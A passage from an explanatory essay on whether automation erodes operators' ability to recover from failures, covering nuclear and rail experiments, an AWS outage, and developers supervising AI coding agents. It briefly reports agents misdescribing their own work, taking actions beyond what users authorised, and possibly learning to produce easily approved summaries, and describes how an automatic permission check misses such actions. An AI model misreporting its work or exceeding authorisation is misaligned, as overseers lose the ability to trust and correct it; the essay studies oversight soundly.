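Still, the stuck valve did affect the automation. The procedure system could not go on to its next step until the valve had closed, so it stopped and the crew had to act. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about recovery when automation visibly reaches its limits, but little about recovery when automation keeps going and is wrong.

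The second objection concerns how the experiment measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the experimenters asked operators how important various process readings had been and compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the 2014 meta-analysis had used an equally liberal definition of awareness. That criticism is fair, but it does not make their own questionnaire a better measure of what operators knew at the time.

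Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and they were probably right. A simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference between crews. A study of this size could therefore miss a considerable decline in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios. They again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94%. Power is calculated for an effect of an assumed size, so they could still have missed a smaller decline, but the reanalysis makes a large one much less likely.

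The fourth objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own reports of being out of the loop. They preferred measured performance because people may dislike a system just for being new. That preference is reasonable where the reports and the measurements conflict, but the reports are still a reason to look harder for any harm the measurements missed.

Finally, the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether better routine work came with worse recovery. This matters for the lumberjack effect as a whole, but less for whether more automation makes recovery worse, because that only requires comparing the crews after something has gone wrong.

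### The argument over what counts as failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the main objection. They argued that researchers define automation failure either so narrowly that they exclude real accidents or so broadly that the term explains little. They proposed three kinds of failure: the breakdown of a single component, a fault in how several parts work together, and a mismatch between the automation and the people using it. They put mistakes by people and organisations in a separate category.

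The 2009 crash near Amsterdam shows why a narrow definition of automation failure is unsatisfactory. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) explain that the autothrottle cut power because it had wrongly entered the mode it uses just before touchdown. They argue that, to the people operating a system, any loss of the automation's support is an automation failure, whichever part caused it. An engineer using a narrower definition might say that the autothrottle had followed its rules and that something else had failed.

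Others doubted that a list of failures was the right tool. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warned that the names can affect who gets blamed. After an accident, investigators look to the technology if the problem is called "automation failure" and to the operator if it is called "human performance challenges", and they may overlook the organisation that never tested the two together. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to extend the idea further, to whole systems of many people and machines.

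Under the wider definition, a stuck valve that halts an automatic procedure can count as an automation failure, but this does not fully answer Wickens and colleagues. Operators usually notice when an aid stops, but they may not notice when it gives a wrong answer. More automation could therefore make it much harder to recover from wrong answers without affecting recovery from stoppages.

Endsley defended the lumberjack effect in a reply the same year. She accepted that the stuck valve was a realistic automation failure, but agreed with the other four objections. She added that crews who had dealt with one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by another in the next three scenarios.

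Endsley also saw signs of the effect in three earlier studies that Jamieson and Skraaning had cited against it. All three results were in the predicted direction, with p-values of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.16. One study had only six participants and another had three in each condition, so a significant result from either would have been surprising. Three weak results in the same direction are stronger evidence together than any one of them alone. But the result with p = 0.14, from the air traffic controllers, compares an unreliable aid with no aid, so it bears on the weaker claim.

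Her other evidence was a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. She classified 58% of them as cases of poor awareness or being out of the loop. The list shows that experienced pilots have these problems outside the laboratory. But like other accident records, it leaves out most successful recoveries, and it doesn't compare degrees of automation, so it can't show that pilots with more automation recover less often.

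In their rejoinder, Jamieson and Skraaning said that crews had not simply learned from the first stuck valve to close the block valve. Some never thought of it, and others did it late or in only some scenarios. The experimenters had also randomized the order of the conditions, so practice is less likely to have favoured one degree of automation, though it could still have made every crew better prepared than a crew in a real emergency.

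The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Endsley regards the lumberjack effect as a tendency that a few contrary studies cannot refute. Jamieson and Skraaning say the effect is supposed to be general, so its defenders should be able to show it in realistic work. Endsley is right that one null result does not disprove a tendency. But if the effect depends on the task, the display and the operator's other duties, as she also argues, a designer cannot assume from experiments with students that it will appear in a nuclear plant.

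A better test would give professional operators several degrees of automation and make the automation itself fail without warning. Each operator would face only one such failure, because after the first they would be looking for the next. Each operator would therefore supply only one measurement, so the experimenters would need far more than eight crews.

### Signallers when the trains run late

*Impact of Automation* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2015) provides further evidence from experts. It compares three ways of routing trains in a realistic simulation of British rail signalling. In the least automated, the signaller set every route. In the middle one, the signaller could set up fixed paths and had to step in only for trains going elsewhere. In the most automated, a program used the timetable to route the trains and, unlike in the other two, decided which should go first when two were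 in conflict.

The signallers reported less workload as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruption. This partly contradicts earlier interviews, in which signallers had said that automation did not reduce their work during disruption. Performance also varied least between signallers under the highest level of automation. Balfe and colleagues saw a strong case for automation but thought the middle level could bring much of the benefit at lower cost.

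These results suggest that automation helps during disruptions as well as on quiet days. But a disruption here means late trains or a broken piece of track, while the routing program keeps working. Like the nuclear study, the experiment examined how people cope with trouble in the system they supervise when they still have their automation. It did not test how signallers would cope if the program stopped or began to send trains the wrong way.

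The more consistent performance is also hard to interpret as evidence about the signallers, because when a program makes most of the decisions, results will be similar whether or not the signallers could make those decisions themselves. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, partly because they had no validated way to do so for signallers, so we don't know whether those who had the least work also knew the least about where their trains were going.

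### When a worse failure is worth the risk

Even where more automation does make recovery worse, it may still be the better choice. A designer has to weigh its benefits in routine work against its costs at failure, and the answer depends on how often failures happen. The following figures are invented. With low automation, each routine case costs 10 and each case in which the automation fails costs 100. With high automation, a routine case costs only 4 but a failure costs 400. If p is the share of cases in which the automation fails, the average costs are

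low automation: 10(1 − p) + 100p = 10 + 90p

high automation: 4(1 − p) + 400p = 4 + 396p

The two are equal when 6 = 306p, so p is about 0.0196, or just under 2%.

| Share of cases with a failure | Average cost, low automation | Average cost, high automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.09 | 4.40 |
| 1% | 10.90 | 7.96 |
| 2% | 11.80 | 11.92 |
| 5% | 14.50 | 23.80 |

High automation costs less on average than low automation until failures exceed about 2% of cases, even though each failure costs four times as much. At one failure in a thousand cases, it costs less than half as much, but a company that looked only at its failures would choose low automation.

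The calculation assumes that both systems fail equally often and that the designer knows how often. If failures are independent, a designer needs about 150 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%. Designers need more experience before relying on the average when failures are worse. If a failure with high automation cost 40,000 instead of 400, high automation would be cheaper only if failures occurred in fewer than about 1.5 of every 10,000 cases, and showing this with the same confidence would take about 20,000 cases without a failure.

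Relying on an average also assumes that enough small savings can make up for one large loss. A delivery company can reasonably treat damaged parcels this way, because it collects the savings and pays for the damage. It can't do so if the failure would bankrupt it, since there would be no later cases in which to earn the money back. And if the failure would kill people who live near a plant, they bear the loss while the owner keeps the savings. At one failure in a thousand cases, the chance of at least one failure in the first thousand is about 63%, even if the average result is good.

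For failures like these, a regulator can set a limit on how often a disaster may happen, then compare average costs only among the designs that meet it. Suppose the limit for an aircraft is one disaster in a million flights. If the automation fails once in 10,000 flights and every unrecovered failure is a disaster, crews must recover from at least 99 in 100 failures. If the automation fails once in ten million flights, the design meets the limit even if crews never recover.

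## Whether the argument carries over to software operations and AI agents

Researchers have mostly tested Bainbridge's argument with pilots, drivers, plant operators and students. Engineers who run online services also depend heavily on automation, which restarts failed servers, spreads traffic between machines and adds capacity without human approval. AI agents now write much of the software, supervised by developers who used to write it themselves. Bainbridge's argument should apply to these engineers and developers to the extent that their work resembles a plant controller's, but the work differs in some respects.

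### Automation in public incident reports

*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) examines the part automation plays in software failures, using the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public failure reports. A search for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing" found 459 reports, of which Nash kept 189 for the final analysis. Nash coded these for whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped with it, and whether someone had to intervene by hand.

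People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents that involved automation. Nash also found that automation could play several competing roles in one incident, and that it sometimes made a failure worse.

The 75% covers only published incidents, so it doesn't show how often automation fails overall. When a program restarts a broken server before any customer notices, the company has nothing to report. Suppose that automation fixes 10,000 faults a year before customers notice, and that another 40 become public incidents, 30 of which need a person. People would then intervene in 75% of the published incidents but in only 0.3% of all faults.

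Nash's finding supports Bainbridge's first premise, that designers leave people to handle the cases the designers could not specify. It doesn't show whether automation had made the engineers worse at handling those cases, because the reports include no comparison with engineers who had kept in practice.

### A night at Amazon Web Services

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure that began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, and many of its other services rely on DynamoDB, a database. Programs reach the database by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, too many to update by hand.

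One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which machines each name should point to. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. That night the automation erased the database's main address in four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
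3. The slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, and every address in it disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in a state that stopped any Enactor from applying later plans, so the automation could not repair the error. AWS engineers traced the failure to DNS within 50 minutes. By 1:15 a.m. they had applied temporary fixes, which also repaired internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored the records at 2:25 a.m.

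A second problem then appeared in the system that manages AWS's rental servers. It has to renew a lease on each physical machine every few minutes, and many leases had lapsed during the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS writes that this situation had "no established operational recovery procedure". Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines at 4:14. All the leases were restored by 5:28.

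Later that morning, automatic health checks began to fail on working equipment because new servers had come into service before receiving their network settings. In response, the automation took healthy capacity away from customers. At 9:36 engineers turned off these automatic removals, which ended the connection errors.

The engineers noticed the failure easily but spent most of the night working out what had gone wrong and how to repair it safely, often without a procedure to follow. Bainbridge expected automation to leave this kind of work to people. The automation's failure also made it harder to intervene, because the outage had damaged some of the engineers' tools, and practice could not have prevented that.

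Nothing in the account suggests that the engineers had lost skills. They may even have had an advantage over plant controllers, who usually receive a finished system from someone else, because software companies can ask the people who build the automation to repair it. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could correct the fault.

AI agents have so far taken over little of this repair work, at least in published research. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within strict limits. No controlled comparison had shown whether either of these two improved recovery in a live service. Most evidence about people who supervise agents therefore comes from programming.

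### What a developer and a plant controller have in common

A coding agent receives a request in ordinary language, then reads and edits files, runs commands and tests the result. Like the plant controller, the developer watches a machine that is usually right, is responsible for the outcome and has to deal with the machine's mistakes. Both also stop doing the work through which they learned how the system behaves. The analogy is close in these respects, but the two jobs differ in at least five ways.

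Engineers can set an alarm for when a plant's temperature leaves its correct range, but a new program or written analysis has no single correct value. Developers can write tests for some of what they want, but an agent's code may pass them all and still be insecure or hard to maintain. This strengthens Bainbridge's argument about checking, because reading unfamiliar code closely enough to find a subtle mistake can take as long as writing it.

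Agents also work faster than people read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Following an agent step by step is therefore often impractical, though the developer can read everything afterwards if the work isn't urgent.

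Much of what a developer knows about an agent's work comes from the agent's own plans and summaries, and agents sometimes misdescribe what they did or why. A plant operator faces a similar problem when the control system and the alarm share a sensor, but with agents it is normal for the same system to do the work and report on it. The developer can avoid this problem by reading the changed code or running independent tests, but that takes the effort the summary was meant to save.

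The person who supervises the agent is usually also the person who wants the job done. This divides their attention, and in the gauge experiments of the 1990s, people neglected the automation only when they had other tasks. It also gives them a reason to approve the agent's work. But users know what they asked for, so they can recognise some errors that an outside inspector would miss.

Finally, much of an agent's work can wait or be undone. Developers keep earlier versions of their code, and an agent that asks a question can wait all night for the answer. This difference weakens the argument most, because Bainbridge's conclusion does not apply where work can stop safely and with little loss. The exceptions include deleted databases, leaked passwords and emails already sent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of almost a million actions by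 customers' agents were irreversible. If an agent took 40 actions in each session and the irreversible ones were spread randomly, about 27% of sessions (1 − 0.992⁴⁰) would contain at least one. Most of those actions would be harmless, but a developer who relies on undoing mistakes has to know which actions are irreversible.

### The claim that overseeing an agent degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the analogy holds for AI agents and that the problem is getting worse. They say someone has to assess an agent's work while it runs, because agents can do costly or irreversible things and testing cannot cover every sequence of actions in advance. But agents produce more work than people can follow. "Oversight degrades the overseer", they write, because repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue,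 in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and because users lose the critical thinking and expertise that supervision needs over time.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies treat approvals as a sign of success when training agents, tired users who approve anything fluent will reward agents for being easy to approve. Later agents may then produce confident summaries and simplified plans that make careless approval more likely.

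Only part of the evidence for this argument comes from agents.

| Claim | Main evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Users stop reading what they approve | Accounts from developers and agent companies | Agents |
| Users rely on shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan | Interviews with developers | Agents |
| Users mistake fluent text or citations for accuracy | Studies of chatbots and other text generators | Other uses of AI |
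| Long use weakens critical thinking and skill | Research on other AI tools, including brain recordings of people writing essays | Other uses of AI and automation |
| Careless approval trains agents to encourage it | Reasoning from research on flattering chatbots | Other uses of AI, and no direct test |

The evidence from agents mostly concerns attention and effort. The claim that supervisors lose abilities over months or years, which gives the argument its name, rests almost entirely on evidence from other settings. That evidence can still be good, but someone who has a chatbot write an essay may not be supervising it, so findings about such users may not apply to people who supervise agents.

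The slogan also fails to distinguish using an agent from overseeing one. A developer who reads every line, asks why the agent chose it and corrects the mistakes is practising some of the skills that supervision requires. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had the AI write code but then worked to understand it did not appear to learn less. If anything weakens an overseer's skills, it is more likely to be leaving the thinking to the agent, because that thinking includes much of the oversight.

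### How 17 developers supervised their agents

Much of what we know about how developers supervise agents comes from interviews. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Passi also co-wrote the argument that oversight degrades the overseer, so these interviews are not independent support for it.

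The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work. Developers began by setting limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, and supervised it mostly by reviewing the result afterwards.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers didn't watch because they had made the tasks small enough to finish quickly, not because their attention drifted, as a controller's can during a long shift. If so, the developers had arranged their work to need less vigilance, which is sensible because people are bad at staying vigilant. This is harder to do as agents work for longer. According to Anthropic, by early 2026 one in a thousand of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes,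 although the median was about 45 seconds.

Developers used four shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. They took its plan as a faithful guide to what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Relying on tests is the best of these shortcuts when a person has written or checked the tests. If the agent wrote the tests as well as the program, the same misunderstanding can make both wrong.

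The last shortcut fits Bainbridge's argument best, because developers who take it trust the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

Several developers also found it hard to work on code they had not written. One spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. Dhanorkar and colleagues call such developers "cognitively distant" from the code. But developers have always had to read their colleagues' code, as one interviewee pointed out. The new risk is that no colleague may understand the code either, leaving nobody to ask when it fails.

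In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang and colleagues analyzed 11,579 programming sessions and found that developers do pass some of the understanding to the agent. This makes the concern understandable, but none of these studies measured whether developers understood less than before or missed more errors, and people may not be good judges of their own decline.

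### What experienced users approve and interrupt

Usage records show what people do over many sessions, without relying on their memory. In Anthropic's February analysis, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between instructions), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to stepping in when something needs correcting.

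That is plausible, but both trends could also appear if experienced users supervised no better than new ones. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt, so the extra interruptions may only replace those refusals. Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. About 32% supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

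The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treated the increase in the same figures as small, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubles but rises by only four turns in a hundred. Neither way of describing the increase shows how many turns warranted an interruption.

Researchers outside the company found that users corrected agents far more often after the fact. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns but pushed back on the results in 45.7%, for example by reporting a failure or asking for a correction. These users were hardly passive, but the logs can show only the problems they noticed.

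Some of the same data suggest that developers missed other mistakes. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote practically all the code that the developer kept. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote part of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could mean better code or less scrutiny. However, code from the agent-written sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line as jointly written code. Developers may have let the agent work alone on prototypes where security mattered less, which would explain part of the difference.

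### Approval fatigue under test

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is poor evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

Anthropic tested whether people were reading the requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

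This is the most direct evidence that people supervising agents stop checking. The decline looks like complacency, but testers who had seen more harmless requests had also been working longer, so a vigilance decrement could have contributed. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic does not say whether its timing was random. If people who click quickly were also more likely to reach 50 requests, part of the decline would come from differences between testers.

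The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers may be more careful with their own projects. The company was also arguing for replacing the user's review with an automatic check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
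| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, about 5%. Adding these testers as a second safeguard after the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers might have done better if the check had handled the routine requests and shown them only the doubtful ones, but the study did not test this.

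Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions for individuals and small teams have used the automatic check by default. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. People therefore make far fewer decisions, and a disproportionate share of those come from sessions where something unusual is happening. Bainbridge's operators were in much the same position after each improvement in the automation.

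### Agents that explain themselves and ask for help

An agent can tell its supervisor in plain language that it is having trouble, which the autopilot in the China Airlines dive could not do. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches.

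Baumann and colleagues found instead that agents rarely stop to ask. Both findings may be right, because if people interrupt only one turn in twenty, agents can ask questions more often than that and still ask rarely. Either way, an agent asks only when something in its work indicates doubt, so it won't ask about a mistake it makes confidently. Someone who has come to expect questions may take the lack of one as reassurance, as FirstEnergy's operators did when their alarms stayed silent.

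People seem to engage more with some questions than with others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans presented for their approval, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a single action. The plans may have been worse than the actions. But users may also have looked at them more closely, because a plan concerns what to build, which users care about and can judge, and it comes when changing course takes little work. Eleven of the 21 developers in the *Hedwig* survey likewise preferred to check in at key milestones. If the type of question affects engagement, frequent requests about small steps are a poor test of whether people can supervise agents at all.

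Selective supervision still depends on knowing when and how to step in. Anthropic had a model rate how much users appeared to know about their task. In sessions that ran into trouble, users rated as experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices, after adjustment for the type and value of the work. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. These findings support Bainbridge's premise that intervening requires knowledge, and also suggest that developers could forget a good deal about writing code without becoming much worse supervisors.

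The comparison has a weakness, because the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent rather than the reverse. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look like a novice.

Other software can do some of the supervising, as the test of dangerous commands shows, but its errors differ from those of a tired person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation that used 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The automatic check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not have agreed to overwriting the project's history. Users know best what they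 have agreed to, and some of the 52 actions were in the test only because an employee had refused them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent acts. They accept that better explanations and tools will help, but doubt that these are enough, because users still need attention and judgement to assess an explanation, and explanations can be wrong. This argument is strongest for explanations from the agent itself and weaker for tests or automatic checks that work whether or not the user is paying attention.

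### Evidence that is still missing

Nobody has yet shown that supervising agents makes people worse at it. The test with dangerous commands followed people through a single session, and Shen and Tamkin measured what programmers learned in little more than half an hour. The large collections of usage data cover months, but they count approvals and interruptions without identifying which actions someone should have stopped. They therefore can't show whether a user who approves everything is negligent or has a very reliable agent.

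A direct test would randomly assign developers to write code by hand, to use an agent and review its work closely, or to use one however they liked. At the start and again after six months, they would all try to find and repair planted faults, some in the software they had been working on and some in code that was new to everyone. Developers who had lost general skill would do worse on both, while those who had only become less familiar with their own project would do worse only on that project and could recover by spending time with its code.

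Such a test would still cover only programming, which accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take for Anthropic's customers. Developers can run tests and restore earlier versions, and they tend to understand the technology's limits. People who supervise agents that answer customers' emails or trade shares may have none of these advantages, and there is even less evidence about how well they supervise.

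## Being authorised to intervene without being able to

Companies already rely on people to catch AI's mistakes, with little evidence of how well people can do it. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The approval records who accepted a change, but that person may have had no real chance of finding a mistake in it.

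### Four conditions for responsibility

Blaming someone for failing to intervene is fair only if they could have intervened. They needed the authority to overrule the system, information that could reveal its mistake, the competence to interpret that information and respond, and enough time to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do it. The paper warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means.

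One of the paper's examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and gives each scan a probability. Suppose a doctor in another building has to sign off the tool's results before the hospital acts on them. The doctor's screen shows the patient's name, the probability and an override button, but neither the scan nor the patient's symptoms. Hospital policy lets the doctor override any result, so they have authority. They have read thousands of scans, so they are competent. They have ten minutes for each result, which is enough time. But their only evidence is the tool's answer, so the information condition is not met.

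The override button is then almost useless. Suppose ten of every 1,000 patients the tool clears are bleeding. A doctor who overrides 50 of those results at random will on average catch half a case (50 × 10/1,000) and send more than 49 other patients for needless checks. The doctor could do better by overriding the results with the highest probabilities of bleeding, but the hospital could get the same benefit without a doctor by lowering the tool's threshold. The records would still list the doctor as having approved the missed cases.

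If the doctor could open the scan with one click, they would have access to the information, and not looking might be negligent. If the hospital then sent 200 results an hour, the doctor would have only 18 seconds for each, which would be too little time to check them properly.

People can also be responsible for lacking one of the conditions. A pilot who is out of practice is partly to blame if they never bothered to practise, but much less so if their airline discourages hand-flying. In the CT example, the hospital chose what the screen shows, so it bears most of the responsibility for a missed bleed, although the doctor could perhaps have refused to sign without seeing the scans.

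### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

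One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain out. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they turned off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

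No instrument showed the operators directly how much cooling water was left. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. They had hours to act, so the main condition missing was information, though Elish thinks they also lacked some of the authority they needed.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems, but also wrote that "except for human failures" it would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that managers' decisions mattered too. They had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that the maintenance workers were trying to clear, and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners to save time and money.

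She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating the last mistake as the main one. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and the news coverage of them, so it can't show how often operators get more blame than they deserve.

She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its screen indicated that the dose had not been delivered, so the technician gave it again. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose. By then, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident. If so, waiting for an investigation before assigning blame would protect some operators,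 though a few cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

### When responsibility makes people careful

One objection is that operators who expect to answer for a failure have a reason to stay alert. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, advises airlines to stress that pilots are responsible for the aircraft's path at all times. The FAA also warns that policies dealing only with the use of automation can shift that responsibility onto the automation. By contrast, the paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands planted by Anthropic had nothing to lose by approving them. Elish herself calls it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

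This reply is convincing when the operator could have done better by trying harder. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking down. Police said she had been streaming a television show. A driver who took the threat of prosecution seriously might have watched the road. But the car's original automatic braking was also switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, and threatening drivers with prosecution doesn't give anyone at the company a reason to turn the braking back on.

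The threat of blame would help even less with the doctor who has the override button, because the doctor cannot examine a scan more carefully if it isn't on the screen. It might lead the doctor to override every result that is not close to zero, which would protect the doctor but burden the patients. Responsibility produces useful care only if it reaches whoever controls the missing condition, which for the CT tool is the hospital or the manufacturer.

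A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Elish points out that no certificate covers how well pilot and autopilot work together. If the autopilot gives the required time and the pilot takes over but fails, only the pilot has fallen short of a standard.

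### What the EU requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that develop high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes making overseers aware of automation bias and enabling them to override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

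Together, the articles directly address three of the four conditions. They cover time less fully, though people could hardly oversee a system effectively if it left them no time to intervene. The doctor with the bare probability score would have a good argument that the system breached Article 14. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little, since many of the AutoCAMS students followed wrong advice even after being warned to check it.

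Neither duty applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which would probably include a tool that reads scans.

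Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers are to keep their competence once the AI does the routine work. It also does not specify how to check that they could manage with part of the system unavailable. The Act is vague because it covers work as different as hiring and border control, and no single practice requirement would suit all of it. An organisation whose overseer has lost the necessary competence may already be in breach of Article 26. But without a required test or record of practice, the organisation and the regulator might not discover the loss until something goes wrong.

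### Rules that count shifts and landings

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, specify how much recent practice reactor operators (*Subpart F—Licenses*) and airline pilots (*§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*) must have.

| | To stay current | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter | 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant |
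| Airline pilot | Three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, in that type of aircraft or an approved simulator | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure |

Both requirements for staying current measure activity. Working shifts keeps an operator familiar with the plant and its normal behaviour, which is useful when something changes, but it provides almost no experience of emergencies. An operator who works five 12-hour shifts a quarter is there for 240 of the year's 8,760 hours. If the plant has one serious abnormal event a year, that operator would face one every 36.5 years on average.

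The reactor rule also allows longer gaps than it seems to. An operator could work the required shifts in the first week of January and the last week of June, and spend almost 24 weeks away from the controls in between. The airline rule's 90-day window moves forward each day, which prevents a gap that long.

A pilot can make three takeoffs and landings without flying much by hand. The rule for some smaller commercial operators, eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, counts only those a pilot made "as the sole manipulator of the flight controls". The airline rule lacks these words, so it is unclear from the text whether a landing by the autopilot counts. It requires only pilots who have not kept up their three takeoffs and landings to show that they can handle an engine failure on takeoff, but other pilots practise this separately in airline training.

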